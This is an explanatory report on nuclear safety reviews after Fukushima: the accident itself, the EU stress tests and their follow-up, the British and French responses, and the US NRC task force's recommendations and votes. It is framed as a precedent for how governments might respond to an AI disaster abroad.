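# Safety reviews after Fukushima in countries that kept nuclear power, and what they suggest about a foreign AI disaster

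## What happened at Fukushima, and what could other countries do about it?

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off electricity at Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor nuclear power station on the north-eastern coast of Japan. Cooling stopped, and the fuel in three reactors melted. It was the worst accident at a nuclear plant since Chernobyl in 1986. Other governments then had to decide what to do about their own reactors. A few chose a phase-out, meaning they would close all their reactors by a set date and build no new ones. Most chose what can be called review-and-resume, in which they inspected their plants, in some cases temporarily suspended part of their programme, ordered changes and then continued.

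### The accident

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy and its safety standards, drew on about 180 experts for its report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015). According to the report, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46, when three of the plant's six reactors were running at full power and the other three were off for refuelling and maintenance. Sensors detected the shaking and automatically shut down the running reactors, which ended the chain reaction. But radioactive decay keeps heating a reactor core after the chain reaction stops, and cooling systems have to carry that heat away. At Fukushima, most of those systems needed electricity, either to run or to be controlled.

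The earthquake damaged the power lines and switching equipment that connected the plant to the grid. Emergency diesel generators started at all six units, and the plant worked as designed for about the next forty minutes.

The seawalls, designed for 5.5 metres, stopped the first tsunami wave, which was 4 to 5 metres high. The second came about ten minutes later and reached 14 or 15 metres. It went over the walls, wrecked the seawater pumps on the shore and poured into the reactor and turbine buildings, where much of the electrical equipment stood at ground level or below. Only one of the thirteen diesel generators kept supplying power, an air-cooled machine at Unit 6 in a separate building on higher ground. Two other air-cooled generators seem to have escaped the water, but they could not supply power because their switchgear was in a flooded basement. Units 1 to 5 had now lost both outside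 power and on-site backup power, which engineers call a station blackout.

The plant had eight hours of battery power for this case. At Units 1, 2 and 4, the water also reached the batteries or their connections, and the instruments failed within about 15 minutes. Operators could no longer read the water level or pressure in the reactors, and they had no written procedure for losing every source of power at once.

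The three reactors then lost their cooling at different times. The operators at Unit 1 had followed procedure and switched off a condenser just before the wave arrived, because it was cooling the reactor too fast. They could not restart it, and the core heated up from then on. Unit 3 still had battery power and pumps driven by the reactor's steam, and these lasted about 35 hours. A similar pump kept Unit 2 cool for almost three days, although the operators could not tell for the first eleven hours whether it was working.

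Staff improvised by using fire engines to pump in fresh water and then seawater, and by collecting car batteries to open the pressure valves at Unit 3. At Unit 1, they had a seawater line and a temporary power supply ready nearly 24 hours after the blackout, but within minutes an explosion of hydrogen from the overheated core damaged both. Explosions followed at Unit 3 on 14 March and at Unit 4 on 15 March. The containment vessels of the three melted reactors failed, and radioactive material escaped into the air and the sea.

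On the first evening, the government ordered people within 3 kilometres of the plant to leave. It widened the zone to 10 kilometres early the next morning and to 20 kilometres that evening. It told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors, and later advised them to leave. More than 100,000 people left their homes because of the radiation, and many still could not return in 2015.

The earthquake and tsunami killed more than 15,000 people. In July 2011 the Near-Term Task Force, a six-person group at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recorded no deaths from the nuclear accident and expected no significant health effects from radiation (Miller, Cubbage and colleagues, 2011, *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident*). So foreign governments were reacting to a loss of control, a mass evacuation and contaminated land rather than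 to deaths from radiation.

### Design basis and defence in depth

Every nuclear plant has a design basis, which is a list of accidents and natural hazards, such as a flood of a given height, prescribed by the regulator. By law, the plant must have safety systems that can cope with each of them. Miller and colleagues trace the idea to American regulators of the 1960s. Events outside the list are "beyond design basis", and the NRC typically added requirements for them only where the gain in safety was substantial and justified the cost.

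Much therefore depends on where the numbers in the list come from. At Fukushima the original flood height was 3.1 metres, the level that a tsunami from Chile had reached at a port in the same prefecture in 1960. There were no records of a large tsunami from the ocean trench directly offshore, which the designers took as support for the low figure. In 2009 the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), made a new estimate of 6.1 metres and raised some pump motors. Between 2007 and 2009 it also ran a trial calculation with a newer model, which assumed an earthquake of magnitude 8.3 off the Fukushima coast and gave a run-up of around 15 metres, close to that of the 2011 tsunami. TEPCO and the Japanese regulator thought this needed further study, so TEPCO and other utilities asked a society of civil engineers to investigate. The society was still working on it when the tsunami struck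 in March 2011, and nobody had taken precautions in the meantime.

The tsunami also hit Onagawa, another plant on the same coast, but its reactors shut down safely. The wave there was about 13 metres high, below the plant's design level of 13.6 metres, according to figures reproduced by the American Nuclear Society.

The other idea a reader needs is defence in depth, the principle that safety should rest on several independent layers, so that when one fails another catches the fault. The IAEA counts five levels:

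1. sound design and operation, to prevent faults
2. systems that detect a fault and bring the plant back to normal
3. safety systems that control the accidents in the design basis
4. measures to limit a severe accident and keep the radioactive material contained
5. emergency response outside the plant, such as evacuation

When the grid failed, the plant left normal operation (level 1), and the diesel generators and other safety systems (level 3) worked. The flood then disabled equipment at the first three levels at once. Level 4 consisted of vents, alternative ways to inject water and the containment, but operators could not use these properly without instruments or power, so the remaining protection was evacuation.

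Suppose three safety layers each fail once in every hundred times they are needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. A flood that disabled all three would be what engineers call a common cause failure. If such a flood is possible, the chance of losing all three layers together is at least the chance of that flood, however good each layer is on its own.

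Other countries could not easily set the accident aside, because flooding and loss of power can also happen at plants that face no risk of a 15-metre tsunami. A storm surge flooded two reactors at Le Blayais in France in 1999, and the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 flooded seawater pumps at a plant in Madras. M. V. Ramana (2013), a Princeton researcher and a critic of nuclear power, called the reply "we don't have tsunamis" a misdirection, since many kinds of disaster can knock out both outside and backup power. His engineering argument seems right. Still, a government that had a stronger regulator than Japan's, and had checked its own plants, could reasonably say they were less exposed. The IAEA found that Japan had divided responsibility for safety among several bodies, and that its rules on periodic safety reviews and severe accidents fell short of international practice.

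### What governments were planning in early 2011

The accident happened while nuclear power was expanding. The IAEA's *International Status and Prospects of Nuclear Power* (2010) counted 441 reactors in 29 countries, supplying a little under 14% of the world's electricity. The number under construction had risen from 33 at the end of 2007 to 60 in August 2010. By the end of 2010 it was 67, including 28 in China, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2011). About 65 countries without a nuclear plant had expressed interest in one. The agency projected that world capacity would grow from 372 gigawatts in 2008 to between 511 and 807 gigawatts in 2030. Japan itself wanted nuclear power to provide half of its electricity by 2030, up from about 30%, according to Duane Bratt's *The Global Political Aftershocks of the Fukushima-Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2012).

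People in the industry spoke of a nuclear renaissance, but it was uneven. All 22 reactors on which construction began in 2008 and 2009 were in China, South Korea and Russia. Of the 60 reactors under construction in August 2010, 11 had been under construction since before 1990, and 31 of the 65 countries interested in nuclear power had no plan to build. In the United States, companies had applied for licences for 28 reactors, but by the end of 2009 the NRC had suspended its review of five of them at the applicants' request. Shortly before the accident, Dick Kovan wrote in the trade magazine *Nuclear News* that the forces driving the renaissance were moving from North America and Europe towards the East.

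Some Western nuclear projects were already in financial trouble before the Fukushima accident, so a project cancelled in 2012 was not necessarily cancelled because of it.

### Four things a government could stop

A government that wanted to respond had four different things within its reach.

- It could shut running reactors. This takes electricity off the grid at once, and someone has to replace it. Germany's 17 reactors, for instance, supplied 28% of its electricity in 2010.
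- It could stop work on reactors under construction. No one loses power, but crews stand idle while the owner goes on paying interest on what it has borrowed.
- It could stop processing licences. A regulator can put applications aside, or go on examining them and withhold the decision. The applicant loses time, and perhaps its investors.
- It could refuse to approve new projects while leaving running plants, and usually plants under construction, untouched. This is an approval freeze, and in the short run it is the cheapest of the four. Its effects may take a year or more to show up at building sites, because projects approved earlier keep the crews busy.

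A "pause" can mean shutting down working reactors or suspending approvals of new ones. In March 2011 Germany ordered a temporary shutdown of seven reactors built before 1980. China suspended approvals of new plants but, by Bratt's count, went on building 26 reactors. This difference makes the length of a pause hard to interpret, because a year without approvals may harm a country less than a month without a tenth of its electricity. Regulators distinguish between operation and licensing. Miller and colleagues addressed both, concluding that neither the continued operation of American reactors nor continued licensing posed an imminent risk to the public.

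It also matters whether the government or the company initiated a pause. Companies had requested the suspension of the five American reviews that stopped before the accident, but in a table of licence applications these would look like a government pause.

### Three groups of countries

Two years after the accident, Ramana sorted countries' responses into three groups in *Nuclear policy responses to Fukushima* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Some countries decided to phase out nuclear power gradually or dropped plans for a first plant. In others, leaders wanted to continue but had to change course because of protests and public opinion. The rest restated their commitment to nuclear power.

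Germany, which decided to close its last reactor by 2022, is the obvious example of a country turning away from nuclear power. In Italy, voters forced the government to change course. Silvio Berlusconi's government wanted to build reactors again after a 1987 decision to phase them out, but voters rejected the plan in a referendum in June 2011. Even there, the accident was not the only cause. Berlusconi lost three other referendums on the same day, and Bratt attributes the result partly to disenchantment with a scandal-ridden prime minister.

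India had 20 reactors and was building six more. Its prime minister, Manmohan Singh, refused to give up nuclear energy and promised a stronger regulator. Ramana is scathing about how officials in such countries argued. The head of India's Nuclear Power Corporation described events at Fukushima as "a well planned emergency preparedness program", and a Polish official gave assurances on 16 March, when nobody yet understood what was happening in the reactors. It is fair to criticize their haste, but that doesn't show whether the reviews that followed were any good, since a government can be glib in public and still order expensive changes.

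The boundaries between the groups are not sharp. Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of Germany's reactors as recently as 2010, so it was arguably pushed too. *Fukushima's shadow* (Davies, 2015) divides the responses into abandonment, status quo and expansion, with Germany, the United States and China as the respective examples. Both schemes sort countries by where their policy ended up, and so leave out what stopped along the way. China can be classed under "expansion" even though it froze approvals.

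Governments would face a similar choice after an AI disaster abroad. They could review the technology, perhaps suspend part of it, and let it resume under new rules, or they could halt the training of more capable AI models indefinitely. Which would they choose, and what would stop?

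## What did the EU stress tests examine, and what did they change?

From June 2011, operators and regulators carried out the EU's stress tests, which reassessed how far every nuclear plant in the European Union could withstand events worse than its design basis. The tests did not require reactors to shut down. Some governments, most notably Germany's, closed reactors in the same period, but that was their own decision. The assessment took 16 months, but the resulting upgrades have taken more than a decade, and some countries had still not finished them in 2026.

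The EU could not have ordered much more, because its law makes a plant's operator responsible for safety and a national regulator responsible for supervising the operator. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose legislation but cannot close a reactor. The fourteen member states with working reactors therefore took part voluntarily, as did Lithuania, which was dismantling its only plant, and neighbouring Switzerland and Ukraine. The European Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) counted 132 operating reactors at 58 sites in the EU. Another 13 had closed permanently since the tests began.

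### From the mandate to the results

On 25 March 2011, two weeks after the tsunami, the heads of government in the European Council called for a safety assessment of every nuclear plant in the EU. They asked the Commission and the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), a body of senior national officials formed in 2007, to design it. An association of Western European regulators had a draft ready by 21 April. According to the French nuclear regulator, ASN, the final agreement came on 25 May, after the Commission accepted the regulators' position.

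The stress tests had three steps. Operators had from 1 June to 31 October 2011 to assess their own plants and propose improvements. National regulators then checked the operators' work and submitted national reports by 31 December. From January to April 2012, experts from other countries reviewed those reports.

In this last step, 80 reviewers from 24 nations examined 17 national reports, according to ENSREG and the European Commission's *Stress tests and Peer Review Process* (2012). In January the reviewers read the reports and sent the regulators more than 2,000 written questions. In February they spent two weeks in Luxembourg questioning each country's team. In March, teams of eight spent three or four days in each country, and nobody reviewed their own country. Each team also visited one nuclear site. These sites had 43 reactors in total, about 30% of those in operation, according to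 the European Commission's *Technical summary on the implementation of comprehensive risk and safety assessments* (2012). Reviewers visited eight more sites in September, partly to ease concerns about plants near borders, and the Commission published its conclusions on 4 October.

The schedule was fast for so many reactors, and it probably depended on regulators who already knew the plants and each other. The tests also took a lot of staff time. ENSREG's *Peer review report* (2012) calls them an exceptional exercise that regulators could not repeat often.

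### The method at one plant

The tests covered three topics. The first was natural hazards, meaning earthquakes, floods and extreme weather. The second was the loss of electricity, cooling or both. The third was severe accident management, which is what staff can do once fuel is overheating or melting.

At Tihange, a Belgian nuclear plant on the river Meuse, for example, the operator first had to state the plant's design basis. In 2011 Tihange had protection against a flood of the size that comes on average once in 400 years. The chance of at least one larger flood in 40 years of operation is 1 − (399/400)^40, or about 10%. With protection against a 10,000-year flood, the level that the peer reviewers treated as good practice, that chance falls to 0.4%. The European Commission recorded that Tihange would adopt the 10,000-year flood as its new design basis and build the protection to match.

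Next, ENSREG wanted operators to consider floods beyond the design basis, raising the assumed water level a little at a time and working out what the water would reach. The answer may hardly change over a wide range of levels, until the water passes a threshold, such as the door sill of a switchgear room, and several safety systems fail together. Engineers call this a cliff edge. Fukushima had one somewhere between the heights of the first and second waves. Once the operator knows where the cliff edge is, it can raise the sill or move the switchgear. The method is the same for earthquakes, with stronger shaking in place of higher water.

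For the second topic, the operator assumed that the plant had already lost power or cooling, whatever the cause, and calculated how many hours would pass before the fuel became so hot that the first damage could be expected. For large pressurised water reactors like Tihange's, ENSREG puts this time at one to four hours after a station blackout if nobody intervenes. The time differs a good deal for other designs.

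| Situation after a station blackout, with no countermeasures | Time until fuel overheats or is uncovered |
|---|---|
| Some boiling water reactors | 30–40 minutes |
| Large pressurised water reactor at full power | 1–4 hours |
| Pressurised water reactor, open for refuelling a few days after shutdown | 1–3 hours |
| Small pressurised water reactor | about 10 hours |
| British advanced gas-cooled reactor | more than 10 hours |
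| Storage pool holding a reactor's entire fuel load | 7–9 hours |

Two reactors at Olkiluoto in Finland and two at Forsmark in Sweden have the shortest times, according to extracts from the Commission's technical document in the trade publication NS Energy. Their emergency cooling depends on electric pumps, and they lack the steam-driven pumps that gave operators more time at Fukushima's Unit 3. The calculations used cautious assumptions, so the real times may be longer.

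These figures assume that staff take no action. ENSREG found that at a typical pressurised water reactor, diesel-driven pumps could extend the time to more than 72 hours. But staff would have to get such equipment working before the time ran out, perhaps in the dark and on a flooded site. They may also lose their instruments, because the batteries were typically designed to last one to three hours, although tests at some plants suggested six to nine.

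This second topic is the best part of the design because operators had to analyse a blackout whatever their country had concluded about tsunamis. Every participating country had concluded either that a tsunami was not a realistic threat to its plants or that its protection against other floods covered it. If the review had stopped there, Ramana's complaint about the reply "we don't have tsunamis" would have applied to it.

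According to ENSREG, practically all countries properly analysed the loss of power and cooling, but only a small number raised the flood level step by step as the specifications required. Nearly half did no formal analysis of how much shaking beyond the design basis their plants could survive, and cited general safety margins instead. ENSREG thought the short timetable was a possible reason, and it accepted that some sites cannot flood because of the shape of the land. For other sites, it recommended that regulators consider having operators do the missing analysis. So for many European plants, the tests established how long staff would have to respond to a blackout, but not how large a flood or earthquake would cause one.

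### Findings and costs

According to the European Commission, national regulators concluded that no plant had to close for technical reasons. The Commission said it had no power to make such a judgement itself. It also reported that practically every plant needed safety improvements, with hundreds of measures in all.

Some of the gaps were basic. Ten reactors had no on-site instruments to measure earthquakes. At four reactors in two countries, staff would have less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or cooling. Only four countries had additional, fully independent safety systems in bunkers or similar protected places. Seven countries already had mobile equipment such as diesel generators, and most of the others planned to buy it.

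Countries also applied international guidance unevenly. The IAEA advises that every plant should withstand ground acceleration of at least 0.1 g, a tenth of the acceleration of gravity, even where earthquakes are rare. Almost all countries applied this minimum, but Germany, Lithuania and the Netherlands did not. Romania's plant was designed for an earthquake expected once in 1,000 years instead of once in 10,000, though it had margins beyond that. France calculated floods only to the 1,000-year level and then added a safety margin, because it doubted that anyone could calculate a 10,000-year flood with confidence at most sites. This doubt is reasonable, since few rivers have more than a century or two of good measurements. The reviewers recommended that France compare its method with those of other countries.

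The European Commission's most awkward finding was that, in many instances, countries had yet to implement the safety measures they agreed on after Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. For example, experts had long known that pressure can build up inside a reactor's containment during an accident, and that a filtered vent can release the pressure while holding back much of the radioactive material. Yet in 2012 Hungary, Slovakia and Ukraine had no plan or schedule to install such vents, and the Czech Republic, Spain and Britain were still considering them.

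Using early estimates by the French regulator, the Commission put the cost of the improvements at €30 million to €200 million per reactor, and at €10–25 billion for all 132. Even the lower total averages about €76 million per reactor, so the Commission evidently did not expect most reactors to cost close to €30 million. It thought new reactors would cost little more than before, since modern designs already met most of the demands.

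### What the tests left out

When the Commission announced the agreement on 25 May 2011, it said the tests would cover man-made hazards, including plane crashes and terrorist attacks (European Commission's *After Fukushima* (2011)). But the same day, Rebecca Harms, co-president of the Greens in the European Parliament, predicted a "stress-free ride" for the industry and said pro-nuclear governments had kept key risks out of the tests (Greens/EFA's *Nuclear stress tests* (2011)).

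Harms was largely right about aircraft. The Commission acknowledged in its technical summary that the safety assessments did not explicitly consider a crash as the start of an accident. Belgium, Germany, Slovenia and the Netherlands extended their own tests to include one. The regulators replied that a crash endangers a reactor partly by cutting off its power and cooling, and that the tests had studied the loss of both. ENSREG and the European Commission wrote that the results gave "valuable insight" into such events.

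The reply covers only part of the danger, because a large aircraft might also break open a building or start a fuel fire. Knowing how long a reactor can survive without power doesn't help much in judging either risk. Rules for new plants require that a crash release nothing outside the containment, but requirements for older plants varied by country. The European Commission acknowledged that neither the safety tests nor the separate security work answered every relevant question about crashes, and it recommended that ENSREG work urgently on a common approach.

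A separate group dealt with sabotage, because national security belongs to member states and few of the safety regulators had any responsibility for it. The member states set up the Ad Hoc Group on Nuclear Security, which met from September 2011 to May 2012. It compared countries' methods and recommended good practices on matters such as physical protection and cyber-attacks. It did not examine individual plants, so no plant's defences against sabotage were tested in the way its defences against a blackout were, though there are good reasons to keep a plant's weaknesses secret.

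A critical study for Greens/EFA (2011) listed further omissions from the tests. They did not examine the quality of pipes, valves and reactor vessels, ageing, or how well companies managed safety. They had no criteria for deciding whether a plant was robust enough, and they relied on the operators' own analyses. Greens/EFA still accepted, in comments on the draft specifications, that the tests could give new information about cliff edges and time limits.

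In the summer of 2012, inspectors found flaws in the steel of the reactor vessel at Doel 3, another Belgian reactor. The stress tests could not have found them because they did not examine the quality of the steel. The tests also had no pass mark, so no plant could fail them. The main result, "no closure required", therefore means that each national regulator, having already licensed its plants, saw no reason to change its mind.

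Regulators could defend the use of self-assessment by saying that the law makes operators responsible for safety, and that national regulators and peer reviewers checked the operators' work. The peer review does seem to have been a real check, since its reviewers criticised large nuclear countries, including France and Britain, and the reports were public. But the reviewers worked mainly from national reports and made only short visits to some of the plants. ENSREG found no indication that any plant breached the terms of its licence, but admitted that peer reviewers could hardly judge compliance in so little time. The public therefore has to trust operators and national regulators for that conclusion.

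The tests also left out emergency response outside the plant, which was directly relevant to Fukushima and is the last of the IAEA's five levels of defence. Campaign groups asked for it to be included during the peer review. According to the European Commission, 111 of the EU's reactors were at plants with more than 100,000 people living within 30 kilometres. The Commission ordered a study of evacuation and other off-site arrangements, which it expected by the end of 2013.

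### Britain and France

Two of the countries that kept nuclear power show how differently governments could respond within the same European process.

Britain's government asked the chief inspector of nuclear installations, Mike Weightman, what the accident meant for existing and planned reactors. Weightman gave an interim report in May 2011, before the stress tests had begun, and a final one that autumn. According to *Climate policies after Fukushima* (Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka, 2013), the review attributed the accident to an event extremely unlikely in northern Europe, combined with inadequate safety specifications in Japan. The government continued with its pre-accident plans for new reactors and made relatively minor changes to regulation.

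The European reviewers still found that British procedures for emergencies and severe accidents needed more work to meet international standards. Britain's gas-cooled reactors heat up slowly, which gives staff more time to respond than at most plants, but most of these reactors had no backup control room. An accident like Fukushima may well have been unlikely in Britain, but the country also needed to be prepared for severe accidents with other causes.

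France, with 58 reactors, went further. After a first round of checks in 2011, the regulator's president, André-Claude Lacoste, said there was "no imminent danger" (Energia.gr's *French nuclear watchdogs see no immediate problems with reactors*). The reactors kept running, and in November the regulator's technical advisers, IRSN, proposed what became the "hardened safety core".

The idea was to choose the few systems that matter most and protect them against far worse events than the rest of the plant is built to withstand. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that the regulator wanted these systems to prevent a severe accident or limit its progress, limit large releases of radioactive material, and let the operator manage the emergency. Strengthening an entire plant to the same degree would cost much more and might be impossible in a building from the 1980s. Switzerland,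 Belgium and Germany already used similar bunkered systems, as did one of the two Finnish plants.

ASN's *Follow-up to the French Nuclear Power Plant Stress Tests* (2020) reports that the regulator made the core a formal requirement for EDF, the state-controlled utility, in June 2012, and in January 2014 specified the earthquake that the core must survive. That earthquake had to be at least 50% stronger than the one each plant already had to withstand, and at least as strong as one expected once every 20,000 years at that site. EDF also created a rapid action force to help a plant in trouble, and by the time the plan closed, each of the 56 reactors still in service had an extra backup generator (ASN (2021)).

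The regulator declared the action plan closed in December 2020, but construction was not finished. At Tricastin in the Rhône valley, EDF still had to strengthen part of an embankment to survive the extreme earthquake, which it planned to do by the end of 2022. The hardened core was also incomplete. According to ASNR, which replaced ASN in 2025, each reactor receives the remaining parts through the safety review it undergoes after about 40 years. A schedule published by ASNR shows the long outages for this review running from 2026 to 2034 for the twenty 1,300-megawatt reactors, so the last of them would have the complete system some 23 years after Fukushima.

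This is practical because heavy work is easier during a long outage that has to happen anyway, and the plant loses less electricity. But until then the reactor runs without the full protection its regulator has judged necessary. Austria's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, recommended that EDF install the core before extending the reactors' lives.

### What became permanent

Before Fukushima, the EU's main nuclear safety law was a 2009 directive that set out general principles and divided responsibilities. Twelve EU countries missed the 22 July 2011 deadline for writing it into national law. That November, the European Commission's *Interim report on the comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests")* (2011) noted that the EU had no common safety standards for nuclear plants and suggested minimum technical criteria for their siting, construction and operation.

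The member states amended the directive in 2014. The European Commission's *Nuclear safety* describes its main provisions:

- Regulators gained stronger powers and more independence.
- Countries must aim to prevent accidents, limit the consequences if one occurs, and avoid releases of radioactive material.
- Every plant needs a safety review at least every ten years, and arrangements for managing an accident on site.
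- At least every six years, starting in 2017, countries must review one another's work on a chosen safety topic.

Several of these duties were existing practice before they became law. For example, all 17 countries in the stress tests already held reviews every ten years. Operators and national regulators remained responsible for safety, and the Commission gained no power to close a plant.

The recurring reviews are the clearest legacy of the stress tests, and they follow the same three steps. The first, from 2016 to 2018, dealt with ageing, which the Greens had criticised the stress tests for ignoring. Nineteen countries took part, and reviewers, other experts and the public sent more than 2,300 questions. The second, from 2021 to 2025, covered fire, partly because no review after Fukushima had done so. It identified 54 areas for improvement in 22 countries, according to ENSREG's *Topical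 Peer Reviews*. Britain stayed in the system after leaving the EU, and its regulator published an action plan on fire in September 2026 (Sims 2026, *Regulator confirms UK's "robust" nuclear sector fire safety standards*). A third review is due from 2027 to 2031, on a topic still under discussion. Regulators have probably been able to keep repeating the reviews because each covers only one subject and so takes much less effort than the stress tests did.

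Plant upgrades went more slowly than the Commission had hoped. Each country published a national action plan around the end of 2012, and experts from other countries reviewed the plans at a workshop in Brussels the following April. The Commission wanted the vast majority of the improvements in place by 2015. ENSREG had been more cautious, agreeing in an April 2012 joint statement with the Commission that full implementation would take a long time.

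Countries had to update their plans by the end of 2014, but after that the reporting became patchy. Greenpeace (2021) studied eleven plants in nine countries and noted that some governments had published several updates since 2015 and others none. France closed its plan five years after the target date. The Czech Republic and Bulgaria filed their final reports only in October 2023, according to the document lists on ENSREG's *Czech Republic* and *Bulgaria* pages.

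Even where a final report came late, work to improve the plants began early. By October 2012, every plant in the tests either had mobile generators and pumps or was well on the way to getting them. Fixed equipment and structural work took longer. ENSREG issued progress summaries in 2019, 2021 and 2024 and plans no more. Some countries still have unfinished actions, according to the European Commission, and ENSREG will keep reporting on those countries until they close their plans.

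## What did the US task force recommend, and how much of it became law?

The United States had 104 reactors in March 2011, more than any other country, and the government ordered none of them to close. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked six of its staff, the Near-Term Task Force, what the accident meant for American plants, and in July they made twelve recommendations. The NRC put the recommendations on backup power and cooling into binding orders in March 2012 and a general regulation in 2019. It rejected the most ambitious recommendation, a rewrite of the regulatory framework. It also never adopted a general rule requiring owners to upgrade their plants to match new estimates of flood and earthquake risk.

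The NRC had far more power than the European Commission. The president nominates its five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. They license every commercial reactor in the country and can order an owner to change a plant or shut it down, so when they did not act, it was mostly by choice.

### The review

On 23 March 2011, twelve days after the tsunami, NRC chairman Gregory Jaczko told the agency's staff to carry out a review in two phases. The first would take about 90 days and look for anything that needed immediate action. The task force received its charter on 30 March and reported on 12 July, slightly later than planned.

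Miller and colleagues had more than 135 years of combined regulatory experience. They could question anyone at the NRC, they heard from the agency's team in Japan, and some joined inspectors at two American plants to see how staff would make decisions in a severe accident. They worked independently of the industry, although they met with its safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Much of the information from Japan was missing or unreliable, because the accident had damaged so much equipment and the Japanese were still trying to stop the release of radioactive material.

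The task force kept to matters clearly connected to the Fukushima accident. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had ordered some general safety improvements without a structured review, and it later removed several because they brought no substantial benefit. The task force wanted to avoid repeating this.

### Why the plants could keep running

The task force concluded that a sequence of events like Fukushima's was unlikely in the United States, and that American plants already had some means of limiting the damage. For example, the NRC had rules on station blackout and large fires and explosions. The task force therefore concluded that continued operation and licensing posed no "imminent risk".

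Yet the task force also called the existing rules a "patchwork". The NRC had separate rules for a few events more severe than plants were designed to withstand, and left others to voluntary industry programmes, such as the guidelines for managing severe accidents. Both plant owners and inspectors gave some of these measures less attention than others.

The two findings are compatible because a risk that is tolerable for a short time can become intolerable if it continues for long. As an illustration, suppose that 100 reactors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a severe accident that better equipment would prevent. If owners take two years to install the equipment, the chance of at least one such accident in the meantime is about 2%. If they never install it, the chance over 40 years is about 33%. Miller and colleagues expected more than 100 reactors to operate for decades, and considered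 an accident with core damage and an uncontrolled release unacceptable even if it harmed nobody's health.

That is a stricter standard than the NRC's safety goals, which concern deaths. One goal is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of prompt death from other accidents. An accident like Fukushima, with a mass evacuation but no deaths from radiation, would barely affect this measure.

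The group also had a legal reason to talk about standards. The NRC must ensure "adequate protection" of the public regardless of cost, and normally has to weigh costs against safety benefits only for requirements that go beyond that level. Miller and colleagues proposed redefining that level of protection. They noted that the NRC had done so after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it imposed new security requirements although it knew of no immediate threat to a plant.

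The task force's view was, in effect, that new knowledge can raise the standard for adequate protection without making existing plants an immediate danger, so plants could stay open while they worked to meet it. This seems reasonable, but it leaves the regulator a lot of discretion over how long owners may take.

### The twelve recommendations

Miller and colleagues grouped their recommendations by purpose. Four of them (3, 6, 10 and 11) called for longer study rather than immediate changes.

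| Purpose | Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer rules | 1. Replace the patchwork with a coherent framework | Commissioners rejected the main proposals in 2014 |
| Protection | 2. Reassess flood and earthquake protection and upgrade it where necessary | Reassessment from 2012; no general rule on upgrades |
| Protection | 3. Study fires and floods caused by earthquakes | No new requirements |
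| Limiting an accident | 4. Prepare for longer station blackouts | Order in 2012, regulation in 2019 |
| Limiting an accident | 5. Install reliable vents at certain boiling water reactors | Orders in 2012 and 2013; no requirement for filters |
| Limiting an accident | 6. Study the control of hydrogen | No new requirements |
| Limiting an accident | 7. Improve instruments and water supply for spent fuel pools | Order on instruments in 2012, regulation in 2019 |
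| Limiting an accident | 8. Combine the separate sets of emergency procedures | Not in the 2019 regulation |
| Emergency planning | 9. Plan for long blackouts and accidents at several reactors at once | Plants reviewed staffing and communications from 2012 |
| Emergency planning | 10 and 11. Study further emergency planning topics, such as radiation monitoring | No new requirements |
| NRC oversight | 12. Give defence in depth more weight in inspections | Depended on Recommendation 1 and lapsed with it |

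The recommendation on blackouts was the most specific. According to the NRC's press release on the report, a plant would have to cope with a station blackout for at least eight hours. It would also need equipment, procedures and training to keep the reactor core and spent fuel pool cool for at least 72 hours, and prearranged deliveries from outside to keep them cool after that. The batteries at Fukushima also had a life of eight hours, so the 72-hour requirement and the outside deliveries mattered more than the eight-hour requirement.

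### The commissioners' votes

Most of the five commissioners voted on how to consider the recommendations instead of voting on the recommendations straight away. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2011) lists Jaczko and William Magwood as approving the paper that carried the report, and Kristine Svinicki, George Apostolakis and William Ostendorff as partly approving and partly disapproving it. On 19 August the commissioners told the staff to set priorities among the recommendations and come back with proposals.

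Chairman Jaczko wanted a decision on each recommendation within 90 days. In written comments, he accused the other commissioners of a "preoccupation with process at the expense of nuclear safety policy". Commissioner Magwood, for example, had suggested separate papers on each of the 34 actions in the report's appendix, which Jaczko thought could take years.

Jaczko also noticed that most of the commissioners had accepted the finding of no imminent risk without further scrutiny, while asking for more analysis of everything else. This was a fair criticism, because that finding allowed 104 reactors to keep running and rested on the same three and a half months of work as the others. But Jaczko did not propose closing any plants either. Jaczko also had reasons to be frustrated with the other four commissioners, who complained to the White House that autumn about how the chairman ran the agency.

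The delay was fairly short. Jaczko had hoped for votes by October 2011, and the NRC issued its first orders in March 2012. In the meantime, Congress passed a spending law that required the NRC to have plant owners reassess earthquakes, floods and other external hazards at their sites, so the commissioners could no longer drop that part of Recommendation 2.

### Licensing went on

The NRC continued licensing during the review. On 21 March 2011, ten days after the tsunami, it renewed the licence of Vermont Yankee for another 20 years. The plant had the same type of containment, Mark I, as the reactors that had just melted down.

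The larger test was Vogtle in Georgia, where a group of utilities led by Southern Company wanted to build two reactors. On 9 February 2012 the commissioners voted 4–1 to license them. No American company had received permission to build a reactor since 1978. Jaczko voted no and wrote, "I cannot support issuing this license as if Fukushima had never happened."

Jaczko wanted a binding condition that the reactors would meet all the new Fukushima requirements before they started operating, though he did not object to the reactors themselves. The majority thought the condition unnecessary because the NRC could impose new requirements on a licensed plant at any time. The design also uses gravity and natural circulation to cool the core for 72 hours without electricity, so a blackout would endanger it much less than it would an older plant.

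The majority turned out to be largely right on this point. A month later, the NRC included Vogtle's new reactors in its order on blackouts, years before either had fuel. Jaczko's condition would have given more certainty about requirements the NRC had not yet written, but the licence did not exempt the builders from those it later wrote. At the end of March 2012, the commissioners licensed two more reactors, at the Summer plant in South Carolina, by the same margin.

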